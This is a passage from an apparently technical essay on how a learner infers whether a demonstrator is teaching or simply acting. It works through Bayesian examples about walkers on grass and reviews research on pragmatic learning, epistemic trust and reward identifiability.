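The park example has four pairs of stance and rule. Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 1/2 to each stance and 1/2 to the grass being allowed. Each pair then occurs in 100 of 400 imaginary parks.

| Grass | Walker | Took the pavement | Took the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
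| Allowed | Literal | 50 | 50 |
| Allowed | Pedagogic | 25 | 75 |
| Forbidden | Literal | 100 | 0 |
| Forbidden | Pedagogic | 100 | 0 |

After seeing one walk on the pavement, the learner could be in any of 275 parks. The grass is allowed in 75 of them, so the probability that it is allowed is 3/11, or about 0.27. This probability falls from 1/2 because everyone avoids forbidden grass, while fewer than half avoid allowed grass. It lies between the literal learner's 1/3 and the pragmatic learner's 1/5 because the people on the pavement include both kinds of walker.

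The probability that the walker is pedagogic falls from 1/2 to 125/275, or 5/11. Pedagogic walkers take the pavement less often overall (125 times in 200, compared with 150 for literal walkers), so seeing someone on it is slight evidence that they are not teaching. The drop is small because most walks on the pavement happen in parks where both kinds of walker keep off the grass.

If the demonstrator walks on the grass, the observer can be certain that grass is allowed. The probability that the demonstrator is pedagogic also rises to 75/125, or 3/5, because teachers walk on allowed grass more often than literal walkers do.

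The 3/11 is the average of the literal and pragmatic answers, weighted by the probability of each stance after the walk (6/11 × 1/3 + 5/11 × 1/5). Using the original probabilities of 1/2 each would give 4/15, which is slightly too low because it ignores the walk as evidence of the walker's stance.

After the learner sees a walk on the pavement, their beliefs about the grass and the walker also depend on each other. Suppose a park ranger then tells the learner that the grass is allowed. The probability of "pedagogic" drops from 5/11 to 1/3, since a teacher would probably have used the grass. If the ranger instead says that the grass is forbidden, the probability goes back up to 1/2. A learner who had stored 3/11 and 5/11 as separate numbers couldn't make either correction.

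Leaving the stance open also prevents one careless walk on the pavement from permanently convincing the learner that the grass is forbidden. Even if teachers always walk on the grass when it is allowed, a learner who thought the walker might be literal would only lower the probability that it is allowed to 1/5, and a later walk on the grass could still correct the mistake.

### Other evidence about the stance

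The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people are as likely to teach in parks that forbid walking on the grass as in parks that allow it. If three quarters of walkers teach where it is allowed but only one quarter do where it is forbidden, the probability that it is allowed falls to 5/21, or about 0.24, after a walk on the pavement.

Other clues, such as eye contact, may change how probable the learner thinks each stance is before considering the route. If the learner could judge this as well as the viewers who saw faces in Trujillo and colleagues' clips, deciding that the walk was "for you" would raise the probability of the pedagogic stance from 50 to 63 percent. After a walk on the pavement, the probability of "allowed" would then be 0.25 instead of 0.27. Even knowing the stance for certain would only change it to 1/5 if the stance was pedagogic, or 1/3 if it wasn't.

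When a learner doesn't know whether a demonstrator is teaching or simply acting, the demonstrator has a reason to make it obvious. Someone who keeps to the pavement to warn the learner off the grass can raise the learner's belief in "forbidden" from 8/11 to 4/5 by first making it clear that the walk is a lesson. Ho and colleagues leave this extension open, and it explains why Carla, the open teacher, might catch the learner's eye before a warning. Eye contact before a walk on the grass would add nothing to the learner's knowledge of the rule.

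### When people start and stop teaching

If a walker is equally likely to be teaching or simply acting, they walk on allowed grass 5/8 of the time. That figure could mean that some people always teach, that everyone teaches sometimes, or that everyone always teaches a little. Learners who make different assumptions about this can draw the same conclusions from one action but different conclusions from several actions together.

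| Model | Assumption about people |
|---|---|
| One stance per person | Some people teach whenever they are watched, and others never do |
| One stance per demonstration | The same person may teach today and simply walk tomorrow |
| A fresh draw at every action | A person can switch between teaching and acting partway through |
| A continuous teaching weight | Everyone cares about the learner's beliefs to some degree, possibly zero |

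Suppose the learner has watched the same walker cross the grass in three other parks, starting each time with even odds on whether this was allowed. Each walk multiplies the odds of "pedagogic" by 3/2. If people keep one stance, the learner is 77 percent sure after the three walks that this person teaches, and seeing them take the pavement in a fourth park lowers the probability that walking on the grass there is allowed to 0.23. If people choose a stance anew for each demonstration, at a rate the learner already knows, the earlier walks give no information about the walker's stance in the fourth park, and the probability is still 0.27.

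Repeated evidence about one park also counts differently. For a given reward, the two models assign these probabilities to a series of actions:

One stance throughout: sum over stances of [P(stance) × P(action 1 | reward, stance) × P(action 2 | reward, stance) × …]

A fresh draw each time: [sum over stances of P(stance) × P(action 1 | reward, stance)] × [the same sum for action 2] × …

Suppose the learner watches the walker show three newcomers around the same park, one at a time. Each newcomer starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, and the walker takes the pavement every time. The learner's probability that the grass is allowed falls to 5.0 percent if the walker's stance is drawn afresh for each walk, but only to 6.6 percent if it stays the same throughout. This is because a person who kept off allowed grass three times was probably a literal walker all along, and a literal walker's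 choice of the pavement is weaker evidence that the grass is forbidden.

In a longer demonstration, it matters whether the demonstrator can switch stance partway through. In the earlier walk with two stretches and a bonus of 1.65 points, a teacher whose first stretch was on the pavement takes allowed grass 79 percent of the time on the second. Suppose the learner sees pavement, then grass. If the walker had one stance for the whole walk, the probability of teaching is 44 percent. If the walker could switch, it is 33 percent for the first stretch and 61 percent for the second, so the learner may conclude that the walker began by simply acting and then remembered that someone was watching. Allowing for a switch also makes it easier to describe a parent who rushes through the first half of tying a shoelace and slows down for the loop.

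Milli and Dragan write the switching version as an "action mixture":

P(action) = α × P(action | pedagogic) + (1 − α) × P(action | literal)

Here α is the probability that the demonstrator acts as a teacher at each step. They also describe a "demonstration mixture", which is closer to one stance per person, since they justify it by noting that different individuals may follow different strategies. In their data, a mixture predicted people's behavior better but did not make the learner's conclusions more accurate.

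With a teaching weight, the learner need not treat teaching and simply acting as two separate stances. The weight is κ from the model of belief-directed planning, and the learner infers it along with the reward. Suppose the learner thinks that weights of 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely. As before, demonstrators with these weights have a 50, 66 and 88 percent chance, respectively, of walking on the grass when it is allowed. After one walk on the grass, the probabilities of the three weights become 24, 32 and 43 percent. After one walk on the pavement, they become 38, 34 and 28 percent, and the probability that the grass is allowed falls to 24 percent.

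If the model uses a weight on teaching, a walker who takes the grass 66 percent of the time has a steady, mild interest in teaching, whereas in a mixture the same walker sometimes teaches and sometimes doesn't. The weight seems to fit the hurried parent better, since the parent wants both things at once. A stance for each person better suits a group in which some people didn't realize they were supposed to teach.

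### How common teachers are

The starting probability of 1/2 has so far been an unsupported assumption. A learner who has met many demonstrators can instead estimate the share who teach and use that for the next one. Suppose each person keeps one stance and the learner initially considers every possible share equally likely. If 8 of the first 10 demonstrators turned out to be teaching, the estimate is (8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 3/4. A stranger's walk on the pavement then lowers the probability of "allowed" to 0.24. If only 2 of the 10 had been teaching, the estimate would be 1/4 and the same walk would leave that probability at 0.30.

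The learner usually doesn't know who was teaching and has to estimate the share of teachers from behavior. In parks where the grass is known to be allowed, the proportion of walks on the grass should be 1/2 plus a quarter of the share of teachers. If 65 of 100 different walkers take the grass, the best estimate is that 60 percent are teachers, but the true share could be anywhere from about 23 to 97 percent. With 10,000 walkers, the margin of error shrinks to about four percentage points either way. The estimate still assumes that literal walkers have no preference, since walkers who enjoyed grass would produce the same total without any teachers.

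A learner can also keep track of people who teach only some of the time. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) does this for helpfulness in a model of how children decide whom to believe. The model has three levels: what the child expects of people in general, how often this particular person is helpful, and whether the person is being helpful on this occasion. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) explains the middle level as a weighted coin. Each person keeps their own coin from one occasion to the next, and a bell-shaped or U-shaped curve called a beta distribution describes how the coins' weights vary across the population.

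The same structure would work for stance. If the curve is U-shaped, most people either nearly always teach or nearly always simply act, which is close to one stance per person. If it has a narrow peak, everyone teaches at about the same rate, and knowing somebody's history hardly helps to infer their current stance. A learner using this model doesn't have to choose between those assumptions in advance if it can watch enough people, several times each, to estimate the shape of the curve.

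### Applying the idea to real routes

Ho and colleagues tried to infer stance from the routes people took in their two grid games. They built a computer model, the "uncertain pragmatic observer", that takes a route and infers both the hidden facts of the game and whether the demonstrator intended to be informative.

In the game with safe and dangerous colors, the model rated the routes of people who were showing as more intentionally informative than those of people who were doing (β = 0.09, standard error 0.03, p < .001). Here β is a regression coefficient, not the rationality parameter. If the ratings are probabilities, as the rest of the analysis suggests, the average difference was about nine percentage points in this game and 17 in the game with risky jumps.

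Nine points is a modest shift for a whole route, but one walk through the park would shift the learner's belief much less. Starting from 1/2, the learner's average belief in "pedagogic" would be 50.9 percent after watching a pedagogic walker and 49.1 percent after watching a literal one, a difference of less than two points. The grids give a teacher many more chances to do something that an ordinary player wouldn't.

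The result shows that the routes contain some information about stance, and that a model can extract it without labeled routes. But an average difference doesn't show how often the model would classify an individual correctly, or whether people make the same inference. In the color game, the people who later watched these routes judged which colors were safe, and Ho and colleagues varied what they told these people about the demonstrator's intention. The "sophisticated observer" in Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper doesn't infer stance either, because it is a pragmatic learner that interprets every route as a lesson.

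Another approach is for the learner to switch to a pragmatic interpretation after seeing enough improbable behavior. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a simulated learner that watches a simulated tutor pick two balls from a box. Certain combinations of orange and pink balls achieve one or both of two goals, while purple balls, the most common, are useless. If the tutor picks five pairs in a row that are less probable than average, given the number of balls of each color, the learner infers that the tutor is deliberately avoiding purple and becomes more inclined to treat purple balls as irrelevant.

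Learners did best when they used this rule with a tutor trained to make its goals clear. The rule is simple to compute, but the first four improbable demonstrations have no effect and the fifth changes the learner's judgment all at once. A learner with a joint posterior would update gradually. In the park example, five walks on the grass in five different parks would raise the probability that the demonstrator is pedagogic from 50 percent to 60, 69, 77, 84 and 88 percent.

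The rule is also wrong to compare the tutor with a random picker, because a competent tutor with no interest in teaching would avoid useless balls too. To detect teaching, the learner would have to compare the picks with those of a tutor who only wants to reach the goal. The tutor that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained to teach differed from such a tutor. When demonstrating the first goal, it avoided picking orange and then pink, a sequence that achieves both goals and leaves the learner unsure which one the tutor meant.

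A limited search for reward-learning papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that infers a demonstrator's stance. Two related papers, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), draw on machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best examples for a learner. Researchers in that field generally assume that somebody is teaching.

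### Knowledge and helpfulness

Stance is one of several hidden traits that a learner can infer along with the thing it wants to know. When someone tells a child the name of an object, the child may be unsure of the name, of whether the speaker knows it, and of whether the speaker wants to help. Shafto and colleagues infer all three together:

P(name, knowledge, helpfulness | word) is proportional to P(word | name, knowledge, helpfulness) × P(name) × P(knowledge) × P(helpfulness)

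In the model, a knowledgeable speaker believes the right name, and an ignorant one believes a randomly chosen name. A helpful speaker tends to choose words that lead the child to share the speaker's belief, while an unhelpful speaker tends to do the opposite.

In the simpler version that Eaves and Shafto use for word learning, an object has four possible names. Helpful speakers always say the name they believe is right, and unhelpful speakers never do. Suppose a child starts with a probability of 0.6 that a speaker is knowledgeable and the same probability that the speaker is helpful, then hears the speaker call a ball a shoe. The probability of helpfulness falls to 0.33 and that of knowledge to 0.44, because the speaker may be lying or may not know the word. If the speaker had said "ball", the probabilities would have risen to 0.91 and 0.78.

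Shafto and colleagues compared their model with four published experiments on four-year-olds, and its predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. A starting probability of 0.6 for both traits fitted the children's behavior. In one experiment, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid candy. The children always chose that cup until they heard that the puppet was a liar, after which about 77 percent chose the other one.

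Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet. Their behavior fitted a starting probability of 0.9 for helpfulness and three times the four-year-olds' resistance to new evidence. With these settings, one act that a three-year-old knew to be unhelpful would lower the child's expectation that the same person will help next time from 0.90 to only about 0.68, while a four-year-old's would fall from 0.60 to 0.30. Shafto and colleagues point out that the younger children may not have understood the word "liar". Eaves and Shafto later applied the same kind of model to experiments on people from eight months old to adulthood, and again found that expectations about intent changed with age while reasoning about knowledge did not change appreciably.

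These models show that a learner can estimate somebody's intentions while learning from them, but an unhelpful speaker in these models is always a deceptive one. Naming an object usually has no purpose apart from telling somebody its name, so the models don't need to include a speaker who is neither informing nor deceiving. Walking does have other purposes, so a learner in the park might have to consider whether a walker is simply walking, teaching or deceiving.

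Adding deceivers can cancel out the effect of teachers. A deceiver, who wants the grass to stay empty, avoids it as often as a teacher takes it. If the learner thinks teachers and deceivers are equally common, their average probability of taking the grass is one half, the same as a literal walker's. After one walk on the pavement, the learner's probability that the grass is allowed is then 1/3, however many literal walkers there are.

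### Whether the behavior is relevant at all

A person's behavior may also concern something the learner cannot represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup too close to someone, who pushes the arm away. The robot's model of what people want includes the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from the person. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

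Ideally, the robot would infer the person's objective together with β, the rationality parameter. A push that makes little sense under any objective in the robot's model would then suggest a low β, and the robot would hardly change its estimate of the objective. That calculation is too slow to do while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues replace it with a yes-or-no variable for whether the push is relevant.

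The robot first works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then estimates β from the difference in force:

estimated β = k ÷ [2 × (actual force² − least force²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. For such an arm, the estimate is 7 if the squared forces differ by 0.5, and 0.5 if they differ by 7. A higher estimate makes the push more likely to be relevant, and Bobu and colleagues used recordings of 12 people's corrections to work out how much more likely. The robot then adds up the two possibilities, as the learner in the park adds up the two stances. The more likely it is that the push was irrelevant, the less the robot changes its estimate of what the person wants.

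In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this robot with one that treats every push as relevant. The new method kept the arm closer to the path people wanted when they corrected something the robot couldn't represent, but made no significant difference when the robot could represent it. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

Relevance and stance both help a learner interpret behavior that looks inefficient, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. Someone who jiggles the robot's arm while pushing it down, to make sure the robot notices, uses more force than the change in height requires. This lowers the robot's estimate of β, so it learns less from the correction, even though the person was trying to make it clearer. If the robot also considered that the person might be teaching, it could interpret the jiggling as emphasis and learn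 more from the correction.

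## When teaching and an unusual preference look the same

Treating a demonstrator's stance as unknown helps only if acting and teaching lead to different behavior. In the park, the literal walker has so far had no preference between the two routes, so frequent walks on allowed grass have counted as a sign of teaching. But some people like walking on grass, and a literal walker could be a grass-lover, who takes allowed grass three quarters of the time whether or not anyone is watching and keeps to the pavement where the grass is forbidden.

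The indifferent teacher behaves exactly like the grass-lover in front of a learner who starts with even odds on the rule. Each walk the learner sees on allowed grass multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 3/4 ÷ 3/4, and each walk on the pavement multiplies them by 1/4 ÷ 1/4. Both factors equal 1. If every walk takes place in a new park, so that there is always something to teach, a learner who started with even odds between a teacher and a grass-lover will still have even odds after a thousand walks.

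More walks do rule out other explanations. If somebody walks across the grass in 75 of 100 parks that allow it, the odds of a teacher over an indifferent literal walker rise by a factor of about 480,000, and so do the odds of a grass-lover over an indifferent literal walker.

A quantity is identifiable if its different values predict different behavior, so that enough data would determine it. If the walker can only be indifferent or a teacher, stance is identifiable from walks in parks that allow walking on the grass. It is no longer identifiable from these walks once the learner considers that the walker might be a grass-lover.

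In a park that forbids walking on the grass, everyone keeps to the pavement, so behavior can't show whether a walker is teaching or simply acting, even if there are no grass-lovers. Suppose again that one walker shows a series of newcomers around, either teaching on every walk or simply acting on every walk, and that the learner doesn't know the rule. After the first walk, the learner's probability that the walker is teaching falls from 50 percent to 5/11, or 45.5 percent, as before. It climbs back to 47.4 percent after three walks and 49.98 percent after ten, because as the learner becomes sure that the grass is forbidden, staying off it stops being evidence against teaching.

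### Preferences that imitate teaching

At β = 1, a walker who takes the grass three quarters of the time acts as if it were worth about 1.1 points more than the pavement. Those points can come from enjoying the grass, from wanting to teach, or from both:

liking for grass + κ × 2/3 = 1.1

Here κ is the value of a full unit of the learner's belief, and 2/3 is the gap between the learner's belief after a walk on the grass (1) and after a walk on the pavement (1/3). The teacher has no liking for grass and a κ of 1.65, while the grass-lover has a liking of 1.1 and a κ of zero. Someone with a liking of 0.55 and a κ of 0.82 would behave like both of them. An observer can infer only the total, liking + (2/3)κ, from the walks, which leaves one equation with two unknowns.

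A similar substitution works for every teacher in the formal models. A pedagogic demonstrator maximizes the task reward plus a bonus that depends on the learner's beliefs, so a literal agent with that sum as its reward function will make the same choices with the same probabilities. Such an agent seems to be a teacher, since it acts for the sake of what the learner believes. The useful question is therefore whether the person wants something in the world or in the learner's mind, because only the grass-lover would still want the grass with nobody else there.

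Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much broader result. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behavior, so it includes all of the person's rationality and biases. It also includes the person's stance, which is whether they are teaching or simply acting. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior is enough to prove this.

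Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations favors absurd ones, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. In the park, one absurd explanation would be that the walker wants nothing and takes the grass three times in four out of habit. Another would be that the walker dislikes the grass by 1.1 points and tends to choose whatever they like less. This second description is hardly longer than that of a walker who likes the grass, but a machine that acted on it would try to keep a grass-lover off the grass.

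Any program that describes a person's wants and planning can also reproduce the person's behavior. A few more lines turn that behavior into one of the absurd explanations, so these are never much longer than the shortest explanation available. A realistic account of human biases probably needs much more detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation is a single character.

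They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's wants or planning that no observation can supply. The models of stance already make the strong assumption that everybody is noisily rational and is either acting or teaching. The grass-lover example shows that this isn't enough if the learner doesn't also restrict what people might want.

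### Going back and forth over safe tiles

The grass-lover behaves exactly like the teacher only because every learner in the example starts out equally uncertain. The teacher's bonus depends on what the learner believes at the time, while the grass-lover's enjoyment depends only on the route, so their behavior can differ when one learner watches a longer demonstration.

When people taught by demonstration in the color game, they made loops over safe tiles. The 2016 model by Ho and colleagues predicts these loops, because a teacher can repeat an informative step as long as the step back doesn't suggest something false. A person who simply liked colored tiles might loop too, but would have no reason to stop once the learner understood.

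For example, suppose only one color is in doubt, a loop over that color is twice as likely if the color is safe as if it is dangerous, and each loop takes 0.4 points of effort. The table shows what a teacher gains if κ is 5.3, the average fitted value for people who were showing.

| Loop | Learner's belief in "safe" afterward | Teacher's bonus | Bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.88 | +0.48 |
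| 2 | 80% | 0.71 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.47 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.28 | −0.12 |

A teacher who always chose the best option would make three loops and then go to the goal. Someone who gets a fixed amount of pleasure from each loop faces the same choice every time they return to the starting tile, so they will loop forever if the pleasure is worth more than 0.4 points and never if it is worth less. If choices are partly random, the difference is smaller but remains. People who enjoy the loop and repeat it with a probability of 3/4 will make three loops on average, but one in four will make none, and about one in 18 will make at least ten.

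A reward defined only on places and moves therefore can't always reproduce a teacher's behavior. A reward that also depends on the past can reproduce more of it. For example, someone who enjoys the first few loops and then gets bored might also stop after three.

The published averages don't show clearly whether people's loops tailed off in this way. The game had no penalty for extra steps, so even a good teacher had little reason to stop, and some routes ran to more than 25 steps. The statistical test that rejected ordinary planning for the showing group doesn't rule out a taste for colored tiles either, because its model of ordinary planning included no reward other than the game's points. The comparison between the two groups is better evidence against such a taste. It should have appeared in both groups, but the people with no audience mostly took efficient routes.

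### Removing the audience

A learner can make the same comparison within one person by finding out what that person does when nobody else is there. In parks that allow walking on the grass, an unobserved teacher goes back to walking on it half the time, while a grass-lover still does so three quarters of the time. Each walk on the grass now multiplies the odds that the person is a grass-lover by 3/4 ÷ 1/2, or 1.5, and each walk on the pavement multiplies them by 1/4 ÷ 1/2, or 0.5.

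To estimate how many walks the learner needs, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds. If the walker is a grass-lover, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 = 0.131 per walk.

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.00, so the learner should expect to need about 23 walks if the walker is a grass-lover. If the walker is a teacher, the log odds move the other way by 0.144 per walk, and 21 walks should be enough. These are averages, and after 23 walks by a grass-lover the odds would be at least 20 to 1 only 47 percent of the time. To reach those odds nine times in ten, the learner would need about 60 walks.

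The calculation assumes that the teacher believes nobody is watching, so the test works with a hidden observer only if the teacher doesn't suspect one. A teacher who thought there was an even chance of being watched would value the bonus half as much and take the grass 63 percent of the time. A learner who knew about this suspicion would need between 91 and 97 walks to tell the two explanations apart. A learner who didn't know about it, and who expected an unobserved teacher to take the grass half the time, couldn't tell them apart because the walks would favor both almost equally.

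Even a perfect version of this test can't distinguish teaching from everything else that people do for an audience. For example, a performer who likes to be seen on the grass would also go back to half when alone.

### Changing what the learner already knows

A sign at the entrance saying that people may walk on the grass would distinguish the teacher from the performer. If everyone can see that the learner has read the sign, the teacher has nothing left to teach and walks on the grass half the time. The performer keeps walking on the grass because there is still an audience, and so does the grass-lover, who simply likes it.

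Partial knowledge leads to a more detailed prediction. The table shows how the teacher with a κ of 1.65 behaves in front of learners who start with different beliefs.

| Learner's probability of "allowed" before the walk | Teacher takes the grass | Grass-lover takes the grass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 75% |
| 33% | 79% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 57% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

Few ordinary preferences would produce a steady decline like the teacher's. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that a real teacher can rarely predict the learner's beliefs as exactly as the model assumes. A teacher who isn't sure the learner read the sign may keep teaching, and would then look more like a grass-lover.

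### Changing the surroundings

Learners often can't control who is watching or what the audience knows, but they may be able to watch the same person in different environments. Researchers have mostly studied this as a way to identify rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as a constant added to every reward, doesn't affect what the person prefers. Experimental ambiguity arises when the environment never makes the person choose between the options being compared, and a learner can remove it by watching the person in other environments. If the learner can pick any environment, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of places that have their own reward.

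*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify a reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for experts who share a reward and act in different environments. Both results assume the learner already knows how the demonstrators turn rewards into behavior, but a learner who is unsure whether someone is teaching or simply acting doesn't know this.

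A new environment helps the learner tell teaching from simply acting only if the two lead to different behavior there. Rain that makes the grass one point worse for everyone would barely help. The grass-lover would walk on the grass 52 percent of the time and the teacher 49 percent, so the learner would need about 1,100 walks to reach odds of 20 to 1.

Replacing the pavement with a second lawn that everyone knows is open would work much better. The grass-lover walks on grass either way, so takes each lawn half the time. The teacher still takes the doubtful lawn three times in four, because only that walk gives the learner new information. The learner would again expect to need 21 to 23 walks, with the audience still present.

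A recent theorem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* describes when feedback from one environment is not enough to infer a person's preferences. It covers rewards that add up features of a route, such as how much grass it crosses. If every route in a park crosses the same amount of grass, even unlimited feedback there can't reveal how much a person likes grass, but feedback from a park where the amount varies can.

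The same paper introduces a program that teaches rewards. It first chooses environments that together reveal as many of these differences as possible, then chooses feedback within them. In one test, the researchers used 50 small grid worlds and kept ten of them for evaluation. The rewards that learners inferred from this teaching led to the best possible behavior in all ten. Spreading the same amount of feedback evenly over the training worlds gave worse results. The simulated learners know that an expert is teaching them, so the program looks for environments where different rewards would lead to different behavior. To find out someone's stance, a learner would instead look for environments where different stances would, such as the park with two lawns.

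Surroundings can also explain why a person does something odd, as the lakes explained winding walks in the island experiment by Royka and colleagues. Ho and colleagues discuss a study by Király and colleagues in which infants watched an adult bend down and light up an object with their head. Some adults had no free hand because they were holding a blanket around themselves, while others had both hands free, so using the head was either a personal quirk or part of the lesson. When the adult had first called the infant by name, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. The researchers found no reliable difference when the adult hadn't addressed the infant. This fits the idea that infants treat an odd method as worth copying when they think someone is teaching and the surroundings don't explain it.

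### Ruling out preferences in advance

All of these tests rely on some limit to what people might want. A walker who enjoyed doubtful lawns only in front of people who didn't know the rule would pass every test as a teacher. A sensible learner assumes that people don't have such a far-fetched preference, but can't confirm this from the walks.

The color game has such an assumption built in. The learners that Milli and Dragan simulate consider only the game's eight reward functions, none of which makes a colored tile better than a white one. A literal demonstrator therefore has no reason to seek out colored tiles, and a learner that also considered stance would take repeated loops as strong evidence of teaching. This assumption can make a learner overconfident. In the park, a learner who had ruled out grass-lovers would become almost certain that a real grass-lover was teaching.

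A more cautious learner could allow for odd preferences but give each one a low probability. People seem to do something like this. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, studied when observers decide that someone is moving just for the sake of movement. They showed 128 adults in the United States a cartoon character called Tim, who jumped and slid from side to side. All 26 who saw him among colored balls and boxes said that he was sorting the balls. Of the 102 who saw the same movements in an empty space, 50 said that Tim simply meant to move that way, and 33 suggested an outside goal, such as reaching for something.

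These explanations affected what people expected Tim to do next. Among people who saw the empty space and thought the movement was the goal, 84 percent expected him to continue the pattern, compared with 58 percent of those who inferred an outside goal from the same video. In another experiment, a machine pushed Tim through the same movements while he slept, and none of the 30 viewers thought the movements were his goal.

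Schachner and Carey suggest that people conclude "he just wants to move like that" only when ordinary goals fail to explain what they see, because that explanation could fit any movement. An observer therefore has to divide its probability among an enormous number of movements. A goal such as sorting balls predicts far fewer movements, so it gains more support when one of them occurs.

The same reasoning gives teaching a limited advantage over odd preferences. Suppose a learner thinks a walker is as likely to be a teacher as to have a strong taste, and that people with strong tastes are equally likely to love grass or pavement. A long series of walks, three quarters of them on the grass, would rule out the pavement-lover and raise the odds of teaching from even to 2 to 1. The odds would never go higher, because a grass-lover would explain the walks as well as a teacher would. If there were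 20 equally likely tastes and only one matched the teacher's behavior, the limit would be 20 to 1.

Schachner and Carey didn't test this choice directly. The videos showed no audience, and their categories for the answers didn't include teaching or communicating, although nine people thought Tim was entertaining himself or somebody else. Their argument is also compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Schachner and Carey assume that people move efficiently toward their goals, which already rules out people who tend to do the opposite of what they want.

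### When the confusion is harmless

A learner doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable if several reward functions would fit even unlimited data. They point out that this is harmless if all of those reward functions lead to the same result in practice. Let f(R) be everything the data could reveal about a reward function R, and g(R) what the learner wants to work out from R, such as the best route. The data is good enough if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

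The same test works for pairs of reward and stance. A learner who only wants to know whether the grass is allowed doesn't need to distinguish the teacher from the grass-lover. Both take the pavement one time in four if the grass is allowed and every time if it is forbidden, so after one walk on the pavement, the probability of "allowed" is 1/5 for either.

A robot choosing the walker's route home also has an easy decision if the park allows walking on the grass. The grass is better than the pavement for the grass-lover and just as good for the teacher, so the robot can choose it without knowing which one the walker is. But if rain makes the grass half a point worse, the grass-lover still prefers it by 0.6 points, while the teacher prefers the pavement by 0.5. If the walker is equally likely to be either, choosing the grass is better by only 0.05 points on average, and it is half a point worse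 if the walker is the teacher. Watching more walks of the original kind would not help the robot decide.

In the color game, a learner who sees someone loop over orange tiles may think that orange is safe or that it is rewarding. Either belief allows the learner to cross orange tiles on the next grid, but a learner who thinks orange is rewarding may also make pointless detours to reach those tiles.

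Ambiguity that was harmless where the learner collected its data can thus cause errors in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for reward functions that depend on both an action and where it leads. For many kinds of data, if an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, the old data may put no limit on how good that action is there. They also assume that the learner has the right model of how people produce the data. A learner who is wrong about whether the demonstrator is teaching or simply acting has the wrong model, and may confidently infer a reward that the demonstrator's behavior doesn't support.

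## Whether it is safer to assume acting or teaching

A learner that always assumes teaching, or always assumes acting, will sometimes be wrong. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse. They proved that, when the demonstrator and learner share a goal, a literal learner (which assumes acting) watching a teacher never does worse than a pragmatic learner (which assumes teaching) watching someone who isn't teaching. They had expected the answer to depend on the task, but given this result they suggest that building literal learners may be safer. The proof is sound, but it supports that advice only for a designer who cares most about the worst case.

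### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same payoff. Here the players are the demonstrator and the learner, and their payoff can be either the reward the learner earns when it later acts on what it learned or the accuracy of what it infers. U(demonstrator, learner) is the average payoff of a pairing.

Milli and Dragan define the four roles in order, beginning with a literal demonstrator. The literal learner is a best response to this demonstrator, so no other learner would earn a higher payoff with the same demonstrator. The pedagogic demonstrator is an improving response to the literal learner, so teaching earns at least as high a payoff with that learner as simply acting did, though it doesn't have to be the best possible lesson. The pragmatic learner is a best response to the pedagogic demonstrator.

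The theorem ranks the four pairings, with the demonstrator named first in each:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pragmatic learner is a best response to the pedagogic demonstrator.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the pedagogic demonstrator makes an improving response to the literal learner.
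3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), because the literal learner is a best response to the literal demonstrator.

The proof holds for any task and for demonstrators who are irrational in any way, as long as their teaching doesn't leave the literal learner worse off than if they had simply acted.

### Scoring the learner in the park

To check the ranking in the park, we can use as the payoff the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the truth after one walk. A learner who is certain of the truth scores 0, and one who gives it a probability of 1/2 scores −0.693. A learner gets the best average score by reporting the probability that Bayes' rule gives for the walkers it is watching, so the literal and pragmatic learners are best responses, as the theorem requires.

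Take a pragmatic learner watching a teacher. Half of the parks allow walking on the grass. There, the teacher takes the grass three times in four, which makes the learner certain and scores 0. The rest of the time, the learner gives "allowed" a probability of 1/5 and scores ln(1/5), or −1.609. In the parks that forbid walking on the grass, the learner gives "forbidden" a probability of 4/5 and scores −0.223. The average is

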